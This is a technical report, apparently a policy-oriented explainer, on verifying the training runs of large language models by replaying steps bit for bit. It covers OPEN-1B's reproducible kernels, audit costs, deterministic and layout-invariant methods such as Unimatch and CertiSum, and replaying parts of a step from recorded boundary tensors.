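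Most matrix products in OPEN-1B multiply 8-bit integers and add the results as 32-bit integers. These additions are exact, so their order doesn't change the sum. Gensyn chose 8-bit training because its reproducible 16-bit kernels were even slower.

### What OPEN-1B's method costs

On one node, OPEN-1B's software processed 42,100 tokens per second. Donaghy and colleagues also built an optimised 16-bit version of the model in ordinary PyTorch, which processed 288,000, or 6.8 times as many. On six nodes the ratio fell to 5.2, because the PyTorch version spent a larger share of its time waiting for the slow network. OPEN-1B's software used only about 5% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, while the PyTorch version used 27–41%.

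The comparison is between 8-bit and 16-bit training. When both sides used 16-bit arithmetic, the reproducible software was 12.2 times slower on one node and 8.8 times slower on six. Training in 8 bits also reduced the model's quality. After 400 billion tokens, OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 higher than the PyTorch version's, on a loss of about 2.6.

The fixed-order all-reduce between nodes was slower than NCCL's, especially on six nodes:

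| Nodes | Fixed order | NCCL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 s | 0.49 s | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.22 s | 0.77 s | 1.59 |
| 6 | 2.82 s | 0.80 s | 3.54 |

Recursive doubling sends the whole array in every round, while a ring sends one segment at a time. It also needs extra rounds on six nodes, because six is not a power of two and the group of four has to be combined with the remaining pair. The extra two seconds hardly matter in a 28-second step, but they would seriously slow the PyTorch version, which would finish the same step in about 4.2 seconds. On four nodes, the extra time would be about 9% of a PyTorch step, so a developer who wants fast training with this kind of all-reduce should use a power-of-two number of nodes.

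Hashing took another 6 seconds per step, about a fifth of the total time on six nodes. After every step, the software copied the data, weights, optimizer variables and gradients from the chips to ordinary processors and hashed them there. Gensyn expects to eliminate nearly all of this extra time by hashing on the chips. A developer could also hash less often, but inspectors would then have fewer points of comparison.

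Most of the slowdown comes from the kernels, since the gap is widest on a single node, where there is no all-reduce between nodes, and the compared speeds exclude hashing. The kernels are slow largely because they have to return identical bits on very different chips. An inspector with the same chip model as the developer does not need kernels that do this, and so may be able to imitate the layout with much less slowdown.

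### How long an audit takes

Eight H100s process 42,100 tokens per second, or about 5,260 per chip. If one chip keeps up that speed in a replay, a step of the main phase takes

$$\frac{4{,}718{,}592}{5{,}260} \approx 900 \text{ seconds, or 15 minutes.}$$

A step from near the start of training takes 10 minutes to replay, and one from the last tenth of the run, when batches were twice as large, takes 30 minutes. Replaying all 80,957 steps on one chip would take about 2.4 years, so Gensyn relies on many volunteers.

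Gensyn published a checkpoint only every 100 steps, and Donaghy and colleagues do not explain how an auditor reaches a step in between. The obvious way is to load the last checkpoint before it and replay forward. To check step 12,350, an auditor would load the checkpoint from step 12,300 and run 50 steps, which takes about 12 hours on one H100. The auditor can also check the first 49 of those steps, because Gensyn published a hash for every step.

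It therefore makes sense to give each volunteer a whole interval between checkpoints. There are about 810 intervals, and most would take one H100 about 25 hours. Volunteers could also split an interval. If one replays the first half, another can start from the resulting state without trusting the first volunteer, as long as the state's hash matches the published one.

### What Gensyn has shown so far

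The published evidence is strongest for repeating steps on the original cluster. Engineering problems interrupted OPEN-1B's training, and Gensyn completed the run in seven parts. After each restart from an earlier checkpoint, the cluster repeated some steps, and Donaghy and colleagues used the hashes of those steps to validate the restart. These checks tested run-to-run determinism on 48 chips.

OPEN-1B does not test replay on a single device. Rhyner and colleagues note that its method should work for any number of devices, but that its developers report no replay on a different number from the original run. The algorithm looks correct, and anyone can run the released program, but a few reported matches between the cluster and a single chip would be better evidence than the algorithm alone. RepOps is also proprietary, so an auditor has to rely on Gensyn's software for the arithmetic.

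The other major limitation is that OPEN-1B's layout used only data parallelism, partly sharded, in which each virtual rank can finish its whole share of a step without waiting for the others. Large runs also split individual layers across chips and send tokens between chips, so their ranks depend on each other throughout the step.

A replay also has to reproduce the gradient norm and any decision based on it. OPEN-1B's software scaled gradients down when their norm exceeded 1 and skipped five steps whenever it exceeded 5. It scaled gradients in 343 steps and skipped five steps twice. In the remaining steps, a wrong last digit in the norm would not have changed the weights. An auditor who adds the norm's terms in the wrong order could match thousands of steps and then fail on one where scaling occurred.

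### Deterministic mode as a cheaper basis

To imitate the original layout exactly, the inspector needs kernels that return the same bits when rerun on the same model of chip. Training software already offers this with much less overhead than RepOps. NVIDIA's Megatron Core, a library for training large models, has a deterministic mode, which Aithal and colleagues described in October 2026. Rhyner and colleagues put its overhead at 2% and report that it covers the backward pass. Like most deterministic modes, it guarantees the same result only on the same layout.

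If the inspector imitates the original layout, every virtual rank runs the same kernels on tensors of the same shape as the original rank did. Run-to-run determinism should therefore be enough to reproduce each rank's share of the work. The inspector has to reproduce the sums between ranks separately.

vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide for a reinforcement-learning system that uses Megatron, gives an idea of what deterministic training involves. Users switch on the mode, remove one version of the attention software, forbid non-deterministic algorithms and set a fixed amount of scratch memory for matrix products. They also force NCCL to use its ring algorithm. This setting still leaves the order of ranks and the chunk boundaries for the inspector to find out.

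The slowdown will be larger than 2% in some cases. Rhyner and colleagues' measurements of 16-bit training on AMD chips imply that PyTorch's deterministic mode made at least one configuration 37% slower than ordinary training. Some developers may accept such slowdowns for their own benefit, since deterministic runs are easier to debug. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end.

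The inspector also has to preserve the software. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, PyTorch guarantees the results of its deterministic mode only within one release on one platform. The inspector doesn't need the developer's own chips, though. In tests of inference, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that different chips of the same model produced identical bits, but the software versions, number format, kernels and degree of tensor parallelism also had to match.

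### Imitating tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism

The simplest approach for a large model is the one described earlier for Llama 3. The inspector runs one complete copy on 128 chips, with the original tensor and pipeline parallelism, and treats only the 64 copies as virtual. It then combines their gradients in the recorded order, as OPEN-1B's program does.

A smaller cluster also has to imitate the divisions within a copy. For tensor parallelism, the inspector has to keep the original slices of each matrix. In the earlier example of a matrix with 8,192 columns, an inspector with one chip should perform eight separate multiplications of 1,024 columns each, because one large multiplication might use a different kernel.

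The virtual ranks also have to stop wherever the original ranks exchanged subtotals. A typical layer has two such exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a model with 126 layers has about 500 per micro-batch. The inspector runs all eight virtual ranks up to each exchange, stores their subtotals, adds them and gives every rank the total. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens with 16,384 numbers per token, eight subtotals in BF16 take about 2 GB, which is manageable.

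The inspector also has to round at the same points as the original run. If that run passed BF16 numbers from chip to chip in a ring, each chip rounded after adding its own subtotal.

*Pipeline parallelism* is easier to imitate. One chip can run the stages in sequence without copying their timing, as long as it adds each weight's micro-batch gradients in the original order. If the developer's schedule ran the backward passes from the last micro-batch to the first, the inspector can process whole micro-batches in that order, provided it restores the right random numbers for each. The inspector also has to keep separate gradient totals for the input and output uses of a shared embedding matrix, and compute the gradient norm from the original stages' subtotals.

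*Expert parallelism* is the hardest of the three, because each expert processes tokens from many ranks and the gradient of its weights is a sum over all of them. If 64 ranks share a set of experts, the inspector cannot finish one rank's micro-batch before starting the next. It has to run all 64 micro-batches through the model together, one layer at a time, and arrange each expert's input tokens in their original order.

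This takes a lot of storage. In the earlier example, the tensors between layers took 34 GB for one sequence. A mixture-of-experts model with the same dimensions would need about 2.2 TB for 64 ranks with one sequence each. The inspector could keep most of this data in host memory or on disk.

The inspector also needs to know which rank held each expert at that step, so the record must include every move of an expert between chips. The inspector can then group, round and add the expert outputs as the original ranks did. It must also apply any limit on tokens per expert, or on the nodes a token can reach, to the original groups of ranks.

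Some kernels for these models combine calculation with communication between chips, which makes them hard to run on fewer chips. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) describes one for racks of 72 Nvidia chips. It is deterministic because it either forces atomic additions into a fixed order or stores the terms separately and adds them afterwards. An inspector without such a rack would need another program that adds the terms in the same order. The developer could make this much easier by supplying a slower version for smaller clusters and testing during training that both versions give the same bits.

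The way a kernel divides its sums can also depend on how many of the chip's processors are free. Collectives that run during a calculation occupy some of them, so the kernel could divide its sums differently on an inspector's chip that runs no collectives. If the developer's kernels work this way, the inspector has to reserve as many processors as the collectives occupied or fix the division explicitly.

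A developer gains little by misdescribing its layout, because a replay in the wrong layout will usually fail to match. The greater risk is that an honest developer leaves something out of its record. An inspector can sometimes fill the gap by replaying a single step with each likely alternative, such as a ring or tree all-reduce, and seeing which one reproduces the recorded hash. Records of intermediate totals would make this search much quicker. If the total for one node matches but the total for all nodes does not, the missing detail must be in the all-reduce between nodes.

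## Can training be arranged so that the layout does not matter?

An inspector who imitates the original layout has to know it in detail, down to the chunk boundaries of an all-reduce. A developer can spare the inspector most of this work by training with software that produces the same bits in every layout. Such software can add the terms of each sum in the same order in every layout, or it can avoid rounding until a sum is complete, so that the order has no effect.

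In both cases, the developer has to use the software during the original run. If the developer trained with ordinary kernels, the checkpoints contain the rounding errors of one layout. An inspector who replays such a run with exact sums gets slightly different weights, just like an inspector who uses the wrong layout. An inspection agreement would therefore have to require the method before training begins, and the developer's overhead matters more than the inspector's.

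### Kernels that give the same result for any batch size

The simplest kind of layout invariance concerns sums inside a chip, where software often picks a different kernel for each matrix shape. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes *batch-invariant* kernels, which add up each row's terms in the same order regardless of how many other rows there are. For matrix products, the easiest method is to use one kernel configuration for every shape. This is about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library, and the slowdown is greater when the batch is very small.

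Attention is harder because a chip that generates text one token at a time often has to split the sum over earlier tokens to keep its processors busy. Ordinary software calculates how many parts it needs and divides the sum evenly, so 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250. A batch-invariant kernel instead fixes the size of the parts. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

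Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters, which was set to always choose the most probable next token. The model produced 80 different answers with ordinary kernels and the same answer every time with batch-invariant kernels. In a speed test with a smaller model on one chip, the batch-invariant version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

These kernels would remove the effect of micro-batch size on the forward pass, but they do much less for the backward pass. In the forward pass, each token has its own row of the output, so adding tokens to the batch does not add terms to any sum. A weight's gradient is a sum over tokens, so changing the micro-batch size changes which tokens share a subtotal. The article also does not cover sums that the layout splits between chips.

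### One tree for any number of chips

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, extend the idea to tensor parallelism. The difficulty is in the row-split layers, where each chip computes part of every sum. Suppose a kernel works through a sum in eight pieces, $t_1$ to $t_8$, each the total of a few hundred products. An ordinary kernel adds the pieces one after another, so one chip computes

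$$((((((t_1+t_2)+t_3)+t_4)+t_5)+t_6)+t_7)+t_8$$

while two chips compute

$$(((t_1+t_2)+t_3)+t_4) + (((t_5+t_6)+t_7)+t_8).$$

Zhang's team instead makes every layout add the pieces in pairs:

$$((t_1+t_2)+(t_3+t_4)) + ((t_5+t_6)+(t_7+t_8))$$

One chip can compute the whole expression. Two chips can each compute half, with one addition to combine the results. Four chips can each add one pair, and eight can each hold one piece, so that every addition takes place between chips. The same seven additions happen in each case, so the result has the same bits, as long as the chips keep the subtotals in the same number format whether or not they send them.

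This works if the number of chips is a power of two and each chip holds an equal, unbroken run of pieces. Zhang and colleagues prove it by splitting the tree in half repeatedly until each part belongs to one chip. If the number of pieces is not a power of two, the kernel first adds them in sequence, a few at a time, to leave a power of two. For example, a sum of 6,144 products makes 24 pieces of 256. Adding these three at a time leaves eight larger pieces, enough for up to eight chips.

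The kernel stores one partial sum for each level of the tree and carries totals upward, much as Treefold does for OPEN-1B's gradients. The researchers also had to write their own all-reduce, because NCCL's tree algorithm connects the GPUs within a server in a chain.

The tests ran four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using tensor parallelism on up to eight chips and three batch sizes. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary 16-bit inference gave 12 different answers in 12 configurations on one set of problems. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average to about eight, and adding the tree reduced it to one. The probabilities of the five most likely tokens also matched exactly.

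On four Nvidia H20 chips, inference took 22–63% longer than with ordinary kernels. The batch-invariant kernels accounted for 10–33 percentage points of this slowdown, and the tree accounted for another 5–30. Some of the slowdown should be avoidable, since the tree-based matrix kernel is a prototype that reaches only 63% of the standard library's speed.

The method does not yet cover the backward pass. Zhang and colleagues used it in reinforcement learning, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that generated text on four chips with tensor parallelism. But the training program never used tensor parallelism, so its backward pass never had to produce the same result at different tensor-parallel sizes. An inspector could not rely on these kernels to replay a training step in a new layout.

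In principle, a tree could cover the backward pass too. The input gradients of column-split layers are sums of the same kind as the outputs of row-split layers. For the weight gradients, each text sequence could be one piece of the sum, but this would take a lot of memory. In the 400-billion-parameter example, each of the 64 copies of the model processes about 32 sequences per step, and a tree over 32 sequences needs room for six arrays of gradients at once. With 128 chips per copy, these arrays would take up 75 GB on each chip, nearly all of an H100's memory.

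The developer could avoid this by making each piece larger. If a piece is everything that one copy processes in a step, each copy needs only a running total, and the tree covers just the additions between copies. Larger pieces don't disadvantage a small inspector cluster, because it can always work through a whole piece before starting the next. The inspector then does the same thing as with virtual ranks, so for data parallelism, fixing the order in advance is nearly the same method as imitating the original layout.

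### Matching bits in reinforcement learning

Much of the recent work on layout invariance comes from reinforcement learning, not from auditing. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates text with the model, and another trains the model on that text. Both programs compute the probability of each token, and the training method relies on these probabilities matching. But they differ slightly because the two programs use different kernels and layouts.

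A mismatch between the probabilities computed by the text generator and the training program can ruin a run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes VeXact, a text generator whose probabilities match the training program's to the last bit. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model twice. With an ordinary generator, average reward started to fall after step 280 and dropped from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, average reward kept rising and reached 0.753. Developers therefore have their own reason to want matching bits, which should make them more willing to accept such software for inspections.

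VeXact makes both programs use the same kernels and the same order of additions. Zhu and colleagues found that a reinforcement-learning step took 7 to 11 times as long with VeXact as with the unmodified programs, a loss of up to 91% of training throughput. This is an extreme case, because VeXact is a research tool and in these tests it generated text without tensor, context or expert parallelism. Ordinary pre-training does not generate text one token at a time, so fixing the order of additions should slow it far less.

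Zhu and colleagues also found that some kinds of parallelism cannot follow an agreed order. With ring attention, the training program divides a finished text among its chips according to the text's length. The program that generates the text does not know the length in advance, so it cannot group its sums in the same way. An inspector replaying a training step does know the length, because the record contains the finished text.

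### How Unimatch avoids an agreed order

Zhu and colleagues built a system called Unimatch, which lets each program keep its own layout. It removes some sums between chips and performs the others with integers.

For tensor parallelism, Unimatch splits both matrices in each pair of layers by columns. Each chip then computes complete sums for some of the outputs, and the chips only have to put their outputs side by side. Each chip needs all the inputs, so the chips send 2.0 to 2.3 times as much data as usual. They hide most of the delay by sending each finished part of the output while they compute the next.

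Context and expert parallelism need sums done in integers. Integer addition is exact unless the total becomes too large for the format, so its order does not matter. In the earlier example with three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gave 100, while adding 0.8 once gave 101. If the machine first converts everything to tenths, it adds 1,000, 4 and 4 and gets 1,008 in any order. That is 100.8, which rounds to 101 at the end.

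The difficulty is that every chip has to use the same unit, in this case tenths, before it has seen all the numbers. If the unit is too small, the total overflows, and if it is too large, small terms vanish. Unimatch handles this differently in the two cases:

- **Attention.** Unimatch divides each text into blocks of 128 tokens by position. A kernel adds up each block's contribution in floating point, then converts it to 64-bit integers before combining it with other blocks. Instead of offsetting the scores by the largest one so far, Unimatch uses the largest score in the block that contains the current token, which every layout knows from the start. If another block has much larger scores, Unimatch adds its contribution to a separate total with a larger unit. More than 99% of the sums never need this.
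- **Expert outputs.** Each chip converts every expert output to 32-bit integers before adding any of them. The unit comes from an upper limit on how large the outputs can be, which the software works out before sending the token to its experts. To save bandwidth, the chips send the low 16 bits of every total and add the high bits only where they are not empty, which was the case for at most 2 numbers in 100,000.

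Zhu and colleagues compared more than 4,500 pairs of configurations on a 30-billion-parameter model, and every pair matched bit for bit. The configurations included tensor, context and expert parallelism on one to eight chips, random placements of the experts, and experts that moved during the run. They then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on 64 chips, with different layouts for generation and training. The generation and training programs agreed exactly on all 16.6 billion tokens, while the unmodified programs disagreed on 88% of theirs.

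Unimatch achieved this with almost no loss of speed, as steps took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as usual. In one long training step, the training program's peak memory use was 21–34% higher. The forward pass was slightly more accurate on average than in the unmodified version, because the chips rounded fewer subtotals. However, the software has about 43,000 lines of code, and any new operation that splits a sum needs a new kernel.

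### What an inspector could use from Unimatch

Unimatch guarantees bit-for-bit identical results only for the forward pass, because that is all reinforcement learning needs. Parts of its backward pass are also independent of the layout. It adds the input gradients of experts and feed-forward layers as integers, and adds the router's gradients in a fixed order over fixed parts of the batch. But attention's gradients depend on the degree of context parallelism, so an inspector who changed that degree would get different weights after a single step.

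Replaying the forward pass alone is still useful. An inspector could run it on a cluster with a different layout and compare the loss and every layer's output with the record, bit for bit. This would detect a false batch or false starting weights, but not a false update.

Unimatch could also make reinforcement-learning runs easier to check. The inspector has to confirm that the model wrote the text in the record, and generating it again token by token is slow. If the probabilities match exactly and the record includes the random numbers the generator drew, the inspector can process the finished text in one forward pass and check that the generator would have chosen each token.

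Extending the method to weight gradients seems possible. Chips could convert each micro-batch's gradient to integers before adding it to a total, but the developer would have to choose a unit for each tensor before the step begins, perhaps based on the size of the previous step's gradients. Nobody has shown that this works for a large training run.

### Why sums of 4-bit products are often exact

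Exact addition is an old idea, but it is usually slow. Rhyner and colleagues cite an exact method for matrix products that is up to 16 times slower than an ordinary kernel. The slowdown is smaller for simple sums. NVIDIA offers a summation routine that gives identical results on different GPUs by sorting parts of each number into bins according to their size. For large sums on an H200 chip, it takes 20–30% longer than the standard version.

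CertiSum, a method developed by Rhyner and colleagues, uses the fact that sums of 4-bit products often need no rounding. An MXFP4 number is its block's scale multiplied by a multiple of 0.5 between −6 and 6. If every block in a row has the same scale, dividing the row by half that scale turns all its entries into whole numbers between −12 and 12.

The product of two such whole numbers is at most 144. A sum of 8,192 products is therefore at most 1,179,648, which fits in 21 bits. The chips add in 32-bit floating point, which has 24 significant bits, so they can add these products in any order without rounding.

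Sums of BF16 products can need more bits than the accumulator holds. A BF16 number has eight significant bits, so the product of two can have 16, and a sum of 8,192 products can need 29 even if all of them have the same exponent. This is why ordinary 16-bit training rounds constantly and 4-bit training often does not.

Blocks usually have different scales, which leaves less room for the sum below the limit of $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million. The software has to divide each row by half its smallest scale, so the numbers in blocks with larger scales become larger whole numbers. If almost every block in one of the two rows has 16 times the smallest scale, the sum could reach nearly 19 million, which is over the limit. In 200 steps of training on web text, 24 binary digits were enough for 99.2% of the outputs of matrix products.

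The other 0.8% are enough to make a run depend on its layout. 4-bit training is more sensitive to layout than 16-bit training. When Rhyner and colleagues used tensor parallelism on four chips instead of two, 18 times as many next-token predictions changed in MXFP4 as in BF16. A small difference can push a number over a rounding boundary, and in 4-bit training this changes the number a lot because neighbouring values are far apart.

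### How CertiSum certifies a sum

CertiSum lets the chip multiply the matrices with its ordinary fast kernel, then checks which outputs are certain to be exact. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the whole numbers in the two rows that produce an output. The output is exact in every order of addition if

$$T = \sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24}$$

and the numbers are within the range of 32-bit floating point. The formula uses absolute values because positive and negative terms can cancel. A final sum may be small even though a partial sum along the way was too large to hold exactly.

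CertiSum bounds $T$ instead of computing it directly, because computing it for each output would take as much work as the original sum. While converting the numbers to 4 bits, CertiSum collects three statistics for each row: the sum of the absolute values $L$, the largest absolute value $M$, and the sum of the squares $Q$. $T$ can be no larger than $L_a M_b$, because no entry of the second row exceeds $M_b$ in absolute value. Likewise, it can be no larger than $L_b M_a$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to $\sqrt{Q_a}\sqrt{Q_b}$. The smallest of these three limits is the row bound.

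For example, the short rows $a = (3, -1, 2)$ and $b = (4, 2, -1)$ have products 12, −2 and −2, so their sum is 8 and $T$ is 16. The statistics are $L_a = 6$, $M_a = 3$ and $Q_a = 14$ for the first row, and $L_b = 7$, $M_b = 4$ and $Q_b = 21$ for the second. The three limits are 24, 21 and about 17.1, so the row bound is about 17.1, slightly above the true value of $T$.

Checking each output takes the same few operations however long the rows are. If two matrices have 8,192 rows each, the chip collects statistics for 16,384 rows and can then check all 67 million outputs without adding up their products again.

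If the row bound is too high, CertiSum tries two tighter ones. It first applies the same formulas to each block of 32 numbers and adds up the results. If that bound is still too high, it removes all the minus signs and runs the fast kernel again, which gives $T$ apart from possible rounding, and it leaves a margin for that rounding.

A failed check means only that the output might be wrong. CertiSum then recomputes the output by splitting the sum into parts short enough to pass the check, adding the products in 64-bit floating point, or using integers that are several machine words long. The last method has enough room for sums of any practical length, but it is the slowest.

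The proof holds only if the chip's matrix unit keeps at least 24 significant digits when it lines up several products and adds them in one step. The rules for MXFP4 do not require this, so an inspector would have to test each type of chip.

### Combining exact sums across chips

When a layout splits a sum between chips, each chip has to keep its subtotal exact until the end. Suppose one chip's subtotal is $2^{24}+1$ and another's is $-2^{24}$. The true total is 1, but if the first chip rounds its subtotal to 32-bit floating point before sending it, it sends $2^{24}$ and the total becomes 0.

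CertiSum's chips therefore exchange whole numbers and round only after the last addition. They first check that the absolute values of the subtotals add up to less than $2^{31}$ for 32-bit integers, or $2^{53}$ for 64-bit floating point. Below these limits every intermediate total is exact, so the number of chips, the algorithm and the order of addition do not affect the result.

The layouts also have to add the same terms, so CertiSum uses the fixed scaling blocks described earlier. Micro-batches still have to end on a multiple of 32. If a block extended across two micro-batches, the chip would need numbers from the second to set the scale for the first.

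For attention, CertiSum replaces the running maximum with a reference value from two fixed places in the text, the first block and the block that contains the current token. The chips then compute the sums in the numerator and denominator exactly and round only the quotient.

### Tests on AMD and Nvidia chips

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD MI350X and Nvidia GB200 chips, using one chip and then four of each type. On both web text and code, all runs produced the same losses, weights and optimizer variables to the last bit. With the manufacturers' own 4-bit kernels, the losses on the two types of chip differed from the first step. The median difference was about 1%, and the largest was 13% on web text and 20% on code.

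Another experiment changed the layout during a run, which is closer to what an inspector would do. Every 40 steps, the researchers saved a checkpoint and resumed training in a new layout:

| Steps | Chips | Layout |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 1 | Undivided |
| 41–80 | 4 | Data parallelism |
| 81–120 | 2 | Context parallelism |
| 121–160 | 4 | Tensor parallelism |
| 161–200 | 2 | Data parallelism |

With CertiSum, all losses matched those of an uninterrupted run on one chip, as did the weights and optimizer variables at each checkpoint. The ordinary 4-bit version diverged at step 41, and its loss later differed by up to 4.2% on web text and 3.0% on code.

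This is the best evidence so far that an inspector can replay complete training steps in a new layout and get identical bits, because the backward pass and the optimizer also had to match. However, tensor parallelism probably did not split any sums between chips here, since the researchers reused the setup from the comparison of AMD and Nvidia chips, in which it split none. The runs also covered only dense models, and none used pipeline or expert parallelism.

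With CertiSum, training steps took 11.8–60.5% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training for larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer for smaller ones. At the larger sizes, its speed ranged from about the same as 16-bit training to 1.24 times as fast. A developer who currently trains in 16 bits could therefore switch to CertiSum without losing speed, but using 4-bit numbers might reduce quality.

Much of the extra time comes from operations for which the quick check rarely works. CertiSum sends attention and nearly all weight gradients straight to its slower exact kernels, which handle 46–68% of the arithmetic in matrix products. The extra time also depends on the data. CertiSum's steps took 16–22% longer on code than on web text, mostly because of additional checking and exact computation, while ordinary training took almost the same time on both.

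These costs could be higher in a frontier run. The run with changing layouts used 16,384 tokens per step, about a thousandth of the 16 million in the earlier example. A weight's gradient is a sum of one product per token, and 16 million products of up to 144 can add up to 2.3 billion, which is above the limit for 32-bit integers. The chips might therefore have to store and exchange 64-bit subtotals. For 400 billion parameters, these would take 3.2 TB, twice as much as 32-bit gradients.

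### The rest of the training step

A training step also contains sums outside matrix products and attention, such as the gradient norm and, if the vocabulary is split across several chips, part of the loss. The developer has to compute each sum exactly or in a fixed order. Rhyner and colleagues point out that the software also has to normalise the loss after adding the subtotals, unless the divisor is a power of two.

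Mixture-of-experts models need another change if their load-balancing rules apply separately on each machine. In the experiments described earlier, Xin made a global version of each rule that applies to the whole batch and has the same effect in every layout. Global rules require more communication, but with them a replay does not have to reproduce the original grouping of machines.

Xin also collected data from several ranks without rounding. Each rank writes its rows into an array of zeros, and the ranks add their arrays. Since no two ranks write to the same place, every addition is a number plus zero, which is exact.

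### Comparing the methods

The table compares the main methods. The costs come from different tasks and chips, so they show only roughly how the methods rank.

| Method | Number format | What can change | Backward pass | Largest test of matching bits | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | BF16 | Batch size | No | 235 billion parameters, inference | About 60% |
| Tree-based kernels | BF16 | Batch size, tensor parallelism | No | 32 billion parameters, inference on up to 8 chips | 22–63% |
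| Unimatch | BF16 | Batch size; tensor, context and expert parallelism | Partly | 30 billion parameters, 300 reinforcement-learning steps on 64 chips | −2% to 4% |
| CertiSum | MXFP4 | Micro-batches; data, tensor and context parallelism | Yes | 8 billion parameters, 200 training steps on up to 4 chips | 12–61% for larger inputs |

All of these slow training much less than OPEN-1B's method, which made it five to seven times slower, but none yet covers everything an inspector of a frontier run would need. Unimatch is fast and works with mixture-of-experts models, but it does not guarantee the same gradients. CertiSum guarantees whole training steps, but only in a 4-bit format and on a few chips. Rhyner and colleagues expect the approach to work for other formats in which the numbers in a block share a scale, including NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. It should also work for an 8-bit format, although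 fewer sums would pass the quick check.

Besides making the layout irrelevant, exact sums let the inspector write an independent program instead of trusting the developer's kernels, because a correctly rounded sum has only one possible value. With a fixed order, the inspector's program has to copy that order and round intermediate results as the developer's chips do. For a treaty between rival states that use different chips, exact sums would be worth a moderate slowdown.

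A developer training in BF16 today would do better to keep its usual layout, use deterministic kernels and record the order of every sum, so that an inspector can imitate the layout. If Unimatch's integer sums can be extended to the whole backward pass with similar overhead, that advice should change, because the inspector could then choose a layout that suits its own cluster.

Developers can test any claim of layout invariance with little compute. Before the main run, they can train for a few steps in two very different layouts and compare the hashes of the resulting states. This short test might miss rare events, such as a gradient norm that exceeds its limit or a sum that fails every quick check, so they should repeat it from later checkpoints during the run.

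## Can inspectors replay one part of a step instead of all of it?

The methods described so far all repeat whole training steps. An inspector can instead rerun one part of a step, such as the work of a single pipeline stage, on as many chips as originally ran it. The inspector feeds this part the inputs the developer recorded and compares its outputs with the recorded ones. As with virtual ranks, run-to-run determinism is enough, but the inspector doesn't have to imitate thousands of other chips. This method requires the developer to record the *boundary tensors*, which pass from one part of the computation to another.

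A part of a neural network can run alone because it needs very little from the rest. Suppose a pipeline stage multiplies its input $x_i$ by its weights $W$ to get $z$, then applies a fixed function to get its output. *OptPipe* (2025), a paper on scheduling pipelines, sets out what the stage does in the backward pass. It receives the gradient for its output from the next stage, works out the gradient for $z$, and computes

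$$\nabla_{x_i} L = W^\top \nabla_z L, \qquad \nabla_W L = \nabla_z L \, x_i^\top$$

The first result goes to the previous stage and the second to the optimizer. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) splits a small model in two this way and gets exactly the same gradients as without the split.

### Four sizes of piece

In the 400-billion-parameter example, suppose the developer uses the Llama 3 layout described earlier, with 8,192 chips, 64 copies of the model, and 16 pipeline stages of eight chips in each copy. If a micro-batch is one sequence of 8,192 tokens, the inspector could replay any of these pieces:

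| Piece | Chips | Recorded inputs | Outputs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy's share of a step | 128 | Weights, data, random-number states | The copy's gradient, 1.6 TB |
| One stage on one micro-batch | 8 | The stage's weights; activations and gradients from its neighbours, 0.27 GB each | Activations and gradients for its neighbours, 0.27 GB each; weight gradients, 100 GB |
| One tensor-parallel rank between two collectives | 1 | A slice of the weights; the layer's input, 0.27 GB | The rank's subtotal, 0.27 GB |
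| One operator, such as a matrix product | 1 | The operator's input tensors | Its output tensor |

Replaying one copy's share takes about 12 seconds on 128 chips, compared with 12.5 minutes for the whole step. Replaying one stage takes less than half a second per micro-batch on eight chips.

A stage usually adds each micro-batch's weight gradients to a running total, so an inspector checking a single micro-batch needs the totals from before and after it, at 100 GB each. If the inspector replays all of the copy's 32 or so micro-batches on that stage, it needs only the final total. This replay takes only about 12 seconds on eight chips, and the boundary tensors come to less than 9 GB in each direction.

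Replaying one part of a step is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, because the inspector no longer has to run together all the ranks that share the experts. The inspector can replay a single expert from a record of the tokens that reached it, in their original order. The record would be large, though, because if each token goes to eight experts, every layer sends eight copies of it.

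### Checking the gradient sum as plain addition

If the record identifies each copy's gradient and the total, the inspector can check that the gradients add up to the total without running the model. For each weight, the inspector adds 64 numbers, one from each copy, in the order the developer declared and rounds wherever the original chips rounded. For all 400 billion weights, this takes about 25 trillion additions, less than a millionth of the arithmetic in the step.

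The 64 gradients total about 100 TB, but the sum for one weight does not depend on any other weight, so the inspector can request a random sample of weights. A million weights need only 4 MB from each copy, or 256 MB in total. Software like OPEN-1B's makes the sums easier to record because its reduce-scatter moves all the terms for a weight to one chip before adding them, so that chip can hash both the terms and the total.

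The inspector can also check Adam's updates on a sample of weights, because Adam updates each weight separately. The sample must include each weight's two running averages and the factor by which the software scaled the gradients. That factor depends on the norm of the whole gradient, so the developer should record each chip's subtotal of the squared gradients, which takes only a few kilobytes. To check Muon's updates, the inspector needs whole weight matrices instead of individual weights.

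### Storing the boundary tensors or only their hashes

With 16 million tokens per step and 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, the activations that cross one pipeline boundary take up

$$(1.6 \times 10^{7}) \times 16{,}384 \times 2 \approx 5.2 \times 10^{11} \text{ bytes, or about 0.5 TB.}$$

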